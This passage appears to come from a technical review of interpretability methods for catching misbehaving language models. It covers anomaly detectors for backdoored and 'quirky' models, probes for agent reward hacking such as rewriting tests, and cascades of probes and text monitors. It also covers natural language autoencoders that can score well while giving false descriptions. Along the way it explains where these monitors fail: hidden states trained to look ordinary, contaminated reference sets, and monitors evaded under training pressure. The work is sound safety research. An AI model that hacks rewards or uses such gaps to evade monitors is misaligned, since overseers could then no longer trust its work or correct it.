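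These results are less impressive than they look, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob". A program that searched the prompt for "Alice" would have had an AUROC of 1.0. EleutherAI later made the task harder by using 16 names for each character. The reference set contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. The quirky model had learned which names belong to which character, but someone who knew only the reference set could not tell from a test prompt which character its name belonged to. The original detector did significantly worse on this version.

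### A wider search

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used the harder task to test many more detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some read the hidden states directly. Others used estimates of how much each attention head influenced the choice between yes and no, or how much changing the heads would mislead a probe trained to predict the model's answer. For Llama, the team also tried a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs the hidden state itself from a few active features.

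Besides the Mahalanobis distance, the team used a score called the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a new state is with how isolated its nearest neighbours in the reference set are. Suppose the reference set contains a tight group of states about 0.1 apart and a loose group about 2 apart. A new state 1 unit from the tight group is about ten times as isolated as its neighbours there, so it scores near 10. A new state 2 units from the loose group is about as isolated as its neighbours, so it scores near 1. The Mahalanobis distance can miss gaps between groups because it describes the whole reference set by one centre and one shape.

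| What the detector uses | Score | Mistral, average AUROC | Llama, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Influence of attention heads on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Influence of attention heads on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder features | Number never active in the reference set | – | 0.74 |
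| Probe trained on common misconceptions | Probe's output | 0.64 | – |
| Answers to a rephrased question | Size of the change | 0.51 | – |

The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree as on those where they disagree, so they did not depend on the model's answer being wrong. The method is meant to work even when the answer is right, which a text baseline that only checked answers could not do.

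However, the averages don't show the very large differences between tasks. The next table gives the detectors' average AUROC and the best detector's score for each task. The best scores somewhat overstate the performance to expect in practice, since picking the best detector requires knowing the results.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
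| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Part of the failure comes from the test itself. In the science set, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector that responded to the answer would therefore have flagged nearly all the normal test cases too. Llama also failed to learn Bob's rule properly for science questions, hemispheres and sentence pairs, which left little abnormal behaviour to detect.

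But Llama did learn Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, and the average detector was still close to guessing on both. By contrast, Mistral hardly changed its answers with the name on modular addition, yet the best detector reached 0.999. It was probably picking up the kind of name in the prompt rather than a different way of answering.

### How far apart the two contexts lie

Switching to a different score helped little, because most detectors made nearly the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features. Detectors based on attention heads were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where those based on hidden states failed. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

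What mattered more was how far apart Alice's and Bob's contexts lay in hidden space. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_d)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average hidden states in the two contexts and v_1 to v_d are the variances of the d dimensions. No Mahalanobis detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's contexts generally lay closer together than Mistral's.

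A simplified case shows why a separation of 0.01 can be too small. Suppose the hidden states have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance between the centres is then 0.01 × 4,096, or about 41, so they are 6.4 standard deviations apart. A probe trained on labelled examples could find the line between the centres and separate the two contexts almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis detector has no labels and adds up the squared deviations in all 4,096 dimensions. For normal cases, that sum has a standard deviation of about 90, so an extra 41 makes little difference and the AUROC is only about 0.63. A separation of 0.1 adds about 410 and raises the AUROC above 0.99.

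Real hidden states vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show that a detector built without labelled anomalies can miss information that a probe could easily read from the same hidden states, because normal variation obscures it.

EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. On the tasks where detection failed, Llama followed Bob's rule less strongly than Mistral did, but it still clearly followed the rule on some of them. The group concluded that a model could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it gave the work lower priority.

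### Judging a whole batch

A detector can recover some of the lost information by examining many unlabeled test cases together. The most successful batch method, quantum entropy, first rescales the hidden states so that the reference set varies equally in every direction. It then finds directions in which the test batch varies more than the reference set, and gives extra weight to deviations along them.

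In the simplified case with a separation of 0.01, suppose half of a large batch is abnormal. The variance along the line between the two centres is then 1 + 6.4²/4, or about 11, compared with 1 in every other direction. The detector can use this difference to find the line and give it more weight.

For Mistral, quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance on single cases. For Llama, the averages were 0.79 and 0.74. An earlier comparison by EleutherAI found a smaller gain for Mistral, from 0.87 to 0.94. Two other batch methods did no better than the best single-case detectors, so access to a batch is not enough by itself to improve detection.

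The gain also depends on having many abnormal cases of the same kind. If only one case in 1,000 were abnormal, the variance along the telling line would be about 1.04, which would be indistinguishable from noise. If every anomaly were different, no single line would stand out. Bob always follows the same rule for a given task, so the quirky models are an unusually favourable test. A batch method can also produce results only after the model has produced the outputs, so it is better suited to gradually cleaning up training data than to stopping the first dangerous action.

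### Small changes to the model's parameters

Training can make a model's hidden states look ordinary even while the model behaves abnormally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector designed to withstand this by testing how the model responds to small parameter changes instead of reading its hidden states. The detector makes many such changes and checks whether they affect the model's behavior on a new case in the same way as on trusted cases.

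The method records the model's original output for each case, then measures the loss on that output for every altered version of the model. The loss is high when the altered model assigns the original output a low probability. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, damaging that mechanism should raise the loss for both. The table gives an invented example with four altered versions.

| Altered version | Loss, trusted case | Loss, new case A | Loss, new case B |
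|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Case A's loss rises and falls with that of the trusted case, and their correlation is 0.99. Case B's loss has a correlation of 0 with it. The detector averages such correlations over all n trusted cases,

score(x) = (ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_n) / n

and treats a low score as a sign of an abnormal mechanism. The altered versions are not completely random. The sampling procedure keeps them close to the original model and favours those that still perform well on trusted data.

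The method is based on the theory that a hidden mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on combinations of parameters that normal cases hardly use. The team checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to analyse fully. It took 208 directions in parameter space to account for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to small parameter changes on normal images, and 1,605 on images with a hidden trigger. Whether the same holds in large language models is unknown.

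For the main test on language models, the team trained models to reply with a fixed hostile sentence when triggered. In the simplest version, the trigger was a special marker in the prompt. In a harder version, it was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The trusted set had 313 examples, and the baselines were four detectors based on hidden states.

| Test | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | Best hidden-state detector, AUROC | Functional attribution, AUROC |
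|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Hidden states trained to look ordinary, Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Functional attribution was clearly better on the two harder tests. But Keenan and colleagues scored only cases in which the model behaved as intended, so every abnormal case ended in the hostile sentence and no normal case did. Searching the replies for that sentence would therefore have scored 1.0. The detector computes its score from the words of the reply, so it may have been responding partly to the unusual reply rather than to an unusual mechanism. A useful control would be to have an ordinary model write the same sentence and check whether the detector flags it.

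The team also tested the method on a quirky model for addition, where Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The method separated the two contexts perfectly. This answers the objection about unusual replies, since the possible answers were the same in both contexts. However, the test was easy because it used the original names, judged all cases as a batch, and kept the difficulty the same in the trusted and test sets. Detectors based on hidden states could also reach 1.00 on addition, even with the harder set of names. Nobody has yet reported how functional attribution does on the tasks where those detectors failed, such as the sentiment of reviews.

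The method is slow. With 1,000 altered versions, it took about 12 seconds per case for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. The hidden-state detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At the Llama rate, checking 20 reasoning steps separately would take nearly nine minutes. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method only on cases that a faster detector has already flagged. On image classifiers, 250 altered versions worked almost as well as 2,000. If the same held for language models, using fewer versions would cut the time considerably.

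### Harmless cases that look abnormal

All these detectors use the reference set to define what is normal. If that set contains only algebra problems, a model solving a geometry problem will probably activate features that were never active on the algebra problems. A detector that counts new features would flag the solution even if it is correct.

Mechanistic anomaly detectors respond to unfamiliar topics as well as abnormal mechanisms, although they should ignore an unfamiliar topic if the model handles it in the normal way. Keenan and colleagues report as a success that their method also recognises unfamiliar kinds of images, with an AUROC of about 0.87 for images fairly similar to the training data and 0.90 for very different ones. For someone who wants to find only abnormal mechanisms, many of those detections would be false alarms.

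Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, detect unusual internal states by comparing two models. They train a copy of a trusted public model until its hidden states match those of a suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not behaviour that those prompts never trigger, so a large difference between the two models' hidden states on a new prompt suggests something unusual.

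In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about the Harry Potter books, but not when a user merely mentioned them. Gushing prompts scored on average 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and harmless prompts close to the trigger scored 3.7 above. Someone who knew about the behaviour could easily find a cutoff between the two. Another suspect model showed a political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Prompts that triggered the slant averaged 7.0 and near misses averaged 3.7, so a cutoff would be much harder to choose.

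Haselhorst and colleagues treat the high scores of near misses as an advantage because they can lead an investigator to an unknown trigger. This makes sense for a one-off inspection of a model, but the same scores would be a nuisance in a system that has to stop the model or call in a person at every alarm.

Christiano's vault has a version of this problem too. Suppose a burglar tries a new kind of drill and the security system stops him in a way that never occurred in the reference set. The diamond is still there, but part of the reason is new. A detector needs to accept this new reason and still reject a fake diamond, and the reference set alone doesn't provide a way to do both.

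### Harmful cases that look normal

A broader reference set would reduce false alarms, but it is harder to check and more likely to contain the behaviour the detector is meant to find. Even a small share of abnormal states in the set can make such states harder to detect. Suppose normal states have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and abnormal ones lie at about 5. With a clean reference set, an abnormal state is 5 standard deviations from the mean. If 5% of the reference set is abnormal, the mean shifts to 0.25 and the standard deviation grows to about 1.5, so the distance falls to 3.2. At 20%, the distance is 1.8, and a detector with a cutoff of 3 would miss the abnormal state.

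Functional attribution tolerated some contamination of its trusted set in an experiment on an image classifier. Its AUROC was 0.98 both with a clean trusted set and when 1% of the trusted images contained the same hidden trigger as the test images. It fell to 0.97 at 2% and 0.93 at 5%. The AUROC of a version that compares each image with separate classes of trusted images fell further, from 1.00 to 0.88 at 5%. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect, because the classifier processed them using a mechanism that it did not use on the test images.

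For reasoning models, it would be difficult to keep contamination that low. A reference set of traces with correct final answers would treat many errors as normal, because in ProcessBench, solutions to hard problems often reached the correct answer despite a wrong step. This would add to the problem that the hidden states of wrong steps can lie among those of right ones even when the labels are accurate. Checking every step would help remove visible mistakes, though not steps that look sound but that the model reached in an abnormal way.

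The hardest case is a model that behaves well throughout training because this serves a hidden aim. Every example in its reference set would already involve that aim. ARC argues that a detector might still flag the model when it turns against its overseers, because in the reference set the model always decides to answer honestly and its outputs vary only with its beliefs about the world, whereas afterwards they vary with its strategy. But the model could also be described as choosing whatever serves its aim, as it always has, in new circumstances. Which description a detector should follow depends on what counts as a different mechanism, and that has not been defined.

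## Detecting reward hacking from an agent's hidden states

A language model can also go wrong without making a mistake, for example by reward hacking, which means earning the score for a task without doing the task in the intended way. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and is scored by automatic tests. If it rewrites the tests so that they always pass, it gets a perfect score but the program stays broken.

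Training can make reward hacking worse, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent leading models still hack rewards and that some hacks have caused real incidents.

Detecting reward hacking differs from detecting a wrong step because every command and calculation may be correct, which leaves a detector trained on errors with nothing to detect. But an agent that rewrites its tests has presumably processed the fact that they decide its score, so there is more reason to expect a signal in its hidden states than there is with an arithmetic slip.

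### A direction associated with cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, describes probes for this signal. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The team studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

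These rates depend on what counts as a hack. Goodfire's description includes recognising that the task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. The first two are thoughts, and a model could have both and still do the work honestly. The rates also affect how impressive a detector looks, since a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. An anomaly detector would be of little use here because hacking is the normal case.

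The team used simple synthetic code examples to find the signal, which is a direction in hidden space. It subtracted the average hidden state in honest examples from the average in examples of hacking. The team reports that the same signal accompanies hacking by agents on much longer and messier tasks. It also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought.

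The last claim is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a probe and a text monitor each catch 80 of 100 hacks, and their misses are independent. Each will catch about 16 hacks that the other misses, although neither is better. That is a good reason to use both monitors. To be better, the probe would have to catch more hacks than the text monitor at the same false positive rate.

### Whether the model "knows"

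The title of Goodfire's post says that models know when they are hacking, but the text puts "know" in quotation marks. A probe may only be detecting circumstances in which hacking is common, such as an impossible task or a visible test file.

Suppose the tests are exposed in 50 of 100 runs, and the agent hacks in 40 of those and in 10 of the other 50. A probe that detects only whether the tests are exposed would predict hacking with an AUROC of 0.80, without any information about what the agent did. Among runs with exposed tests, it would do no better than guessing. As with probes for wrong answers, comparing attempts at the same task would show whether a probe detects hacking or only exposed tests.

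Goodfire also searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activate the signal most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it would need later in an almost invisible pattern. Neither passage involves an exposed test file, so the signal seems to reflect a fairly general concept of gaming a measure.

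The passages are evidence that a model reading about cheating represents the concept, but not that it applies the concept to its own conduct. The same signal might therefore be strong when an agent considers a shortcut and rejects it, or when it reviews somebody else's code for cheating.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for separate directions in the hidden states for whether a solution is correct, whether it will earn the reward, and whether the model is reasoning about an exploit. A model that knew it was hacking would presumably represent its solution as wrong but likely to score well. The study reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising an exploit in the written answer.

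Another test is whether the signal predicts what an agent does next. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) used a text game about household tasks, with added ways to cheat such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to be finished. Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. The version trained only on hacks had the highest average hacking score in its hidden states, but the version trained on an even mixture cheated far more.

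They then predicted each action from information available one step earlier. The last column gives the share of such actions caught by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps.

| Next action | Information used | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action | Hacking score | 0.57 | 20% |
| Any bad action | Token entropy | 0.60 | 26% |
| Any bad action | All internal signals and the situation | 0.67 | 31% |
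| Explicit cheating | Hacking score | 0.77 | 68% |
| Explicit cheating | Hacking score and token entropy | 0.74 | 61% |
| Explicit cheating | All internal signals and the situation | 0.76 | 60% |

The hacking score was no better than random flagging at catching bad actions in general, but it was useful for catching explicit cheating. It did best on these two measures when used alone. Wilhelm and Kao instead emphasise the area under the precision-recall curve, which rose from 0.13 to 0.16 when they added entropy. Only about 2.5% of steps led to explicit cheating, so flagging 2,000 of 10,000 steps would catch about 170 of 250 cases, and roughly one alarm in twelve would be correct.

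The training labels may explain why a high score often came without cheating. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) introduced this kind of score in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They trained their classifiers to distinguish the hidden states of a model fine-tuned on hacks from those of a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and Wilhelm and Kao did the same. Such a classifier can succeed by recognising which model is writing, including its style, even when that model isn't cheating.

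### What a reader of the text would catch

Many reward hacks are easy to spot in an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed in 2025 that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model's reward hacking in programming tasks by reading its chain of thought, and that this could work far better than reading only its actions and outputs. The drawback is the extra compute, since a second language model has to read everything the first one writes.

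Some text monitors, however, cost little to run. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes one that converts an agent's reasoning, commands and their outputs into a vector of 128 numbers and applies logistic regression to it. On 690 test runs, the monitor caught 83% of the hacks with a false positive rate of 5%. Its AUROC of 0.95 matched that of a language model acting as judge, and it cost several orders of magnitude less, although the two were scored on somewhat different sets of honest runs. A hidden-state probe has to outperform both this kind of monitor and the more expensive judge.

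The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues against using probes to detect reward hacks that a program can confirm from the output. The hacks in its training experiments were often low-effort and obvious. Clever or hidden hacks, where a probe would help most, almost never occurred, so training had little chance to reinforce them.

Some hacks don't show in the model's written reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* proposes to find these without hidden states, by measuring how early in its reasoning a model could already earn the reward. A shortcut usually takes less work than the task, so an unusually early point suggests a hack. Hidden states could probably also help detect solutions copied from memory, because a remembered answer and a derived one can look the same in the text.

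Even a probe that works well may not need the hidden states from the model's original run. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*. They gave four Qwen and Gemma models questions with two possible answers and added either a hint about what the user wanted to hear or, in a test with tools, a planted instruction. They then used monitors to detect whether the addition had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read the hidden states from the original run, while others read the states that the same model produced when it processed an altered copy of the transcript.

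The original states gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the same words in a different format gave 0.95 to 0.97. The original states never beat the best altered copy by more than 0.014. Paraphrases did clearly worse, at 0.87 to 0.91, so the exact wording mattered much more than the original computation. The original states helped more when a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour.

These tasks did not include reward hacking, and the models answered without a chain of thought. But if the result carries over, most of what Goodfire's probes detect would also be available to a model that reads the transcript afterwards. The main advantage of live hidden states would then be practical, because the agent has already computed them and they are available before it acts.

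### Turning token scores into an alarm

A probe can score every token in an agent's run, which may be very long. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao averaged the scores over all tokens of the reasoning, and then over the layers they monitored. Averaging limits the effect of a single stray score, but it also hides a short hack in a long run.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind provide the best evidence on this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's prompt. They detect misuse by people rather than misconduct by the model, but both tasks require finding a short suspicious passage in a very long text.

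The team trained most of its probes on short prompts. It then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them program code.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed | False alarms, short harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| Attention probe, learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
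| MultiMax probe, highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.3% |

Averaging dilutes a few high scores, which explains the first row. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score by accident, about 1% of prompts with 10,000 tokens will set off a false alarm, compared with 59% of prompts with 900,000. An average over a short moving window is a compromise, because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together to set off an alarm.

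Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall error in Kramár and colleagues' main table, at 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe, although they describe their probes in places as better than language models. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. The probe's great advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

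Long texts also complicate training, because a label usually covers a whole conversation or run, while the bad part may begin near the end. An ordinary probe would learn to treat the innocent beginning as suspicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's solution. They average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, and then weight each position t in the training loss by

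w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team used τ = 1. Three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3 then get weights of 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. The probe can rate the beginning as harmless at almost no penalty, provided that it recognises the harmful part. In a harmless conversation, the same weights severely punish any confident alarm.

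### Choosing a cutoff for an agent

A probe that ranks agent runs well may not make a usable alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an agent that had just read a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. The probes had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Gao ran each task ten times and used separate tasks to choose cutoffs meant to limit false alarms to at most 5% or 10% of tasks. A task counted toward that limit if any of its safe runs set off the alarm.

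One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, but at the 5% cutoff it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. Another probe detected about half of them at the 10% cutoff, but gave false alarms on 19% of the tasks with safe attempts. The test tasks evidently differed from those used to set the cutoff.

Counting whole tasks makes the requirement much stricter, because false alarms add up over ten attempts as they do over the steps of a long trace. A team that sets its cutoff at the highest score among its safe tasks also needs at least 59 such tasks to be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is no more than 5%. If the rate were higher, the chance that none of n safe tasks scored above the cutoff would be less than 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. In a second experiment, on an agent that used a web browser, Gao had only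 23 independent safe tasks and therefore set no cutoff.

Hidden states also added nothing measurable to a good text baseline in the test with planted instructions, but they helped on two simpler tasks. At the 5% cutoff, adding them to the text raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64%, and of upcoming refusals from 61% to 72%. The baseline for high-stakes requests used only the words of the request, so part of the gain on that task may reflect a weak baseline.

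### A probe first, a text monitor second

Probes cost less to run than text monitors, but text monitors are often more accurate, so developers combine them. Google DeepMind's version uses a probe with two cutoffs. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower cutoff, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than using either detector alone. Another setting, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, still made fewer errors than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

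Anthropic's system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the hidden states while the model writes its answer. When the score passes a cutoff, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines both raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_text

In the development tests, a probe on all layers did better than probes on fewer layers. Combining a probe with a text classifier reduced successful attacks more than combining two text classifiers, because the probe and the text classifier made fewer of the same mistakes. This is good evidence that a probe can improve a text monitor, even though its information comes from the same text.

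Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of these were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier one that ran a text classifier on every exchange. Running the text classifier on only 5.5% of exchanges would by itself cut that stage's computation by a factor of about 18, and the rest of the reduction probably comes from a more efficient classifier.

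The saving could be far smaller for reward hacking. Dangerous requests are rare, but Goodfire found hacks in at least half of the runs it examined. If every suspected hack went to a text monitor, even a perfect probe would reduce the monitor's work by at most half, and by almost nothing at a hack rate of 96%. Google's arrangement could still save a lot, but only if high probe scores were reliable enough to act on without a check by the text monitor.

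### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Reward hacking arises during training, so a monitor may have to keep working as the model's hidden states change. Qu (2026) tested this in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* by preparing a monitor on an early version of a programming model, without using model-written hacks as training examples. Reinforcement learning then made a later version hack more often, and the unchanged monitor detected the hacks and located them within the traces. This transfer is useful, but it is easier than transfer to an unrelated model because the later version was trained from the earlier one.

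Hu and colleagues warn that penalizing a model whenever a monitor flags a run can teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works at the start of training may fail by the end. They propose confining what the model learns from flagged runs to a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented hacks that the monitors had not detected. Goodfire suggests using alarms to pause runs and find broken or impossible tasks, so that developers can fix those tasks before training continues. That puts less direct pressure on the model to evade the probe, although dropping flagged runs from training would still favour hacks that the probe misses.

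## Translating hidden states into words

Translating hidden states into words can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe for reward hacking can find only reward hacking. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote about despair and drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's hidden states into English sentences and found references to Russian well before the word "vodka". They suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

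However, descriptions are harder to check than a probe's scores. A probe makes one kind of prediction, which researchers can compare with labels, while a description may contain a dozen claims. There are usually no labels for claims about the model's own processing.

### Two models and a text between them

The tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one hidden state in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the hidden state from this description alone.

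Training minimises the average squared distance between the original hidden state h and the rebuilt one:

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

Here z is the verbalizer's description of h, R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E stands for the average over many hidden states. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average hidden state. If the average squared distance is 0.5 from h̄ and 0.2 from the rebuilt states, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

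The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a series of separate word choices, and the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through them. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a hidden state from a middle layer as input. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both parts on these guesses gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

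### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

This objective does not require the description to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cooking" for every hidden state from a legal text and "law" for every hidden state from a recipe. The reconstructor would learn the swap, and the error would be as low as with the right words. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify a hidden state, and a text can do that while describing the state wrongly.

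*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that this can happen. It trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen2.5 7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from guesses Claude had tried to make entirely false. Another Claude model then judged whether the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were true of the text.

| Starting guesses | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
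|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt hidden states almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were false. A likely reason is that even the false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so a description can score well if it gets that token right, even when the rest is false. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful.

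Training does remove material that is useless for reconstruction. In another run, every starting guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, this sentence disappeared from all descriptions, presumably because space was limited and the sentence was the same for every hidden state. False claims can survive because they vary with the hidden state.

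The experiment used a small model and little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to which NLA to trust.

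Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out another weakness of the objective in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The reconstructor must produce a single best guess, so the reward can't distinguish descriptions that fit different sets of hidden states with the same average and spread. For example, in one dimension, one description might fit states that are −1 or +1 equally often, and another might fit states on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1. Lek and colleagues instead reward descriptions for how well they predict the whole distribution of possible states. In three model families, this slowed the growth of invented claims while keeping the gains in useful information.

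### Claims about the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions contained facts the researchers already knew, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores on five such tests rose during training for three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The team acknowledges that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but can't show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

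To check whether the verbalizer was passing information in a private code, the team also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and then ran the reconstructor again. The FVE fell only slightly, so little of the information depended on exact wording or order. However, this test can't detect false statements that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. In the example of the swapped labels, "cooking" would still indicate a legal text after translation into French.

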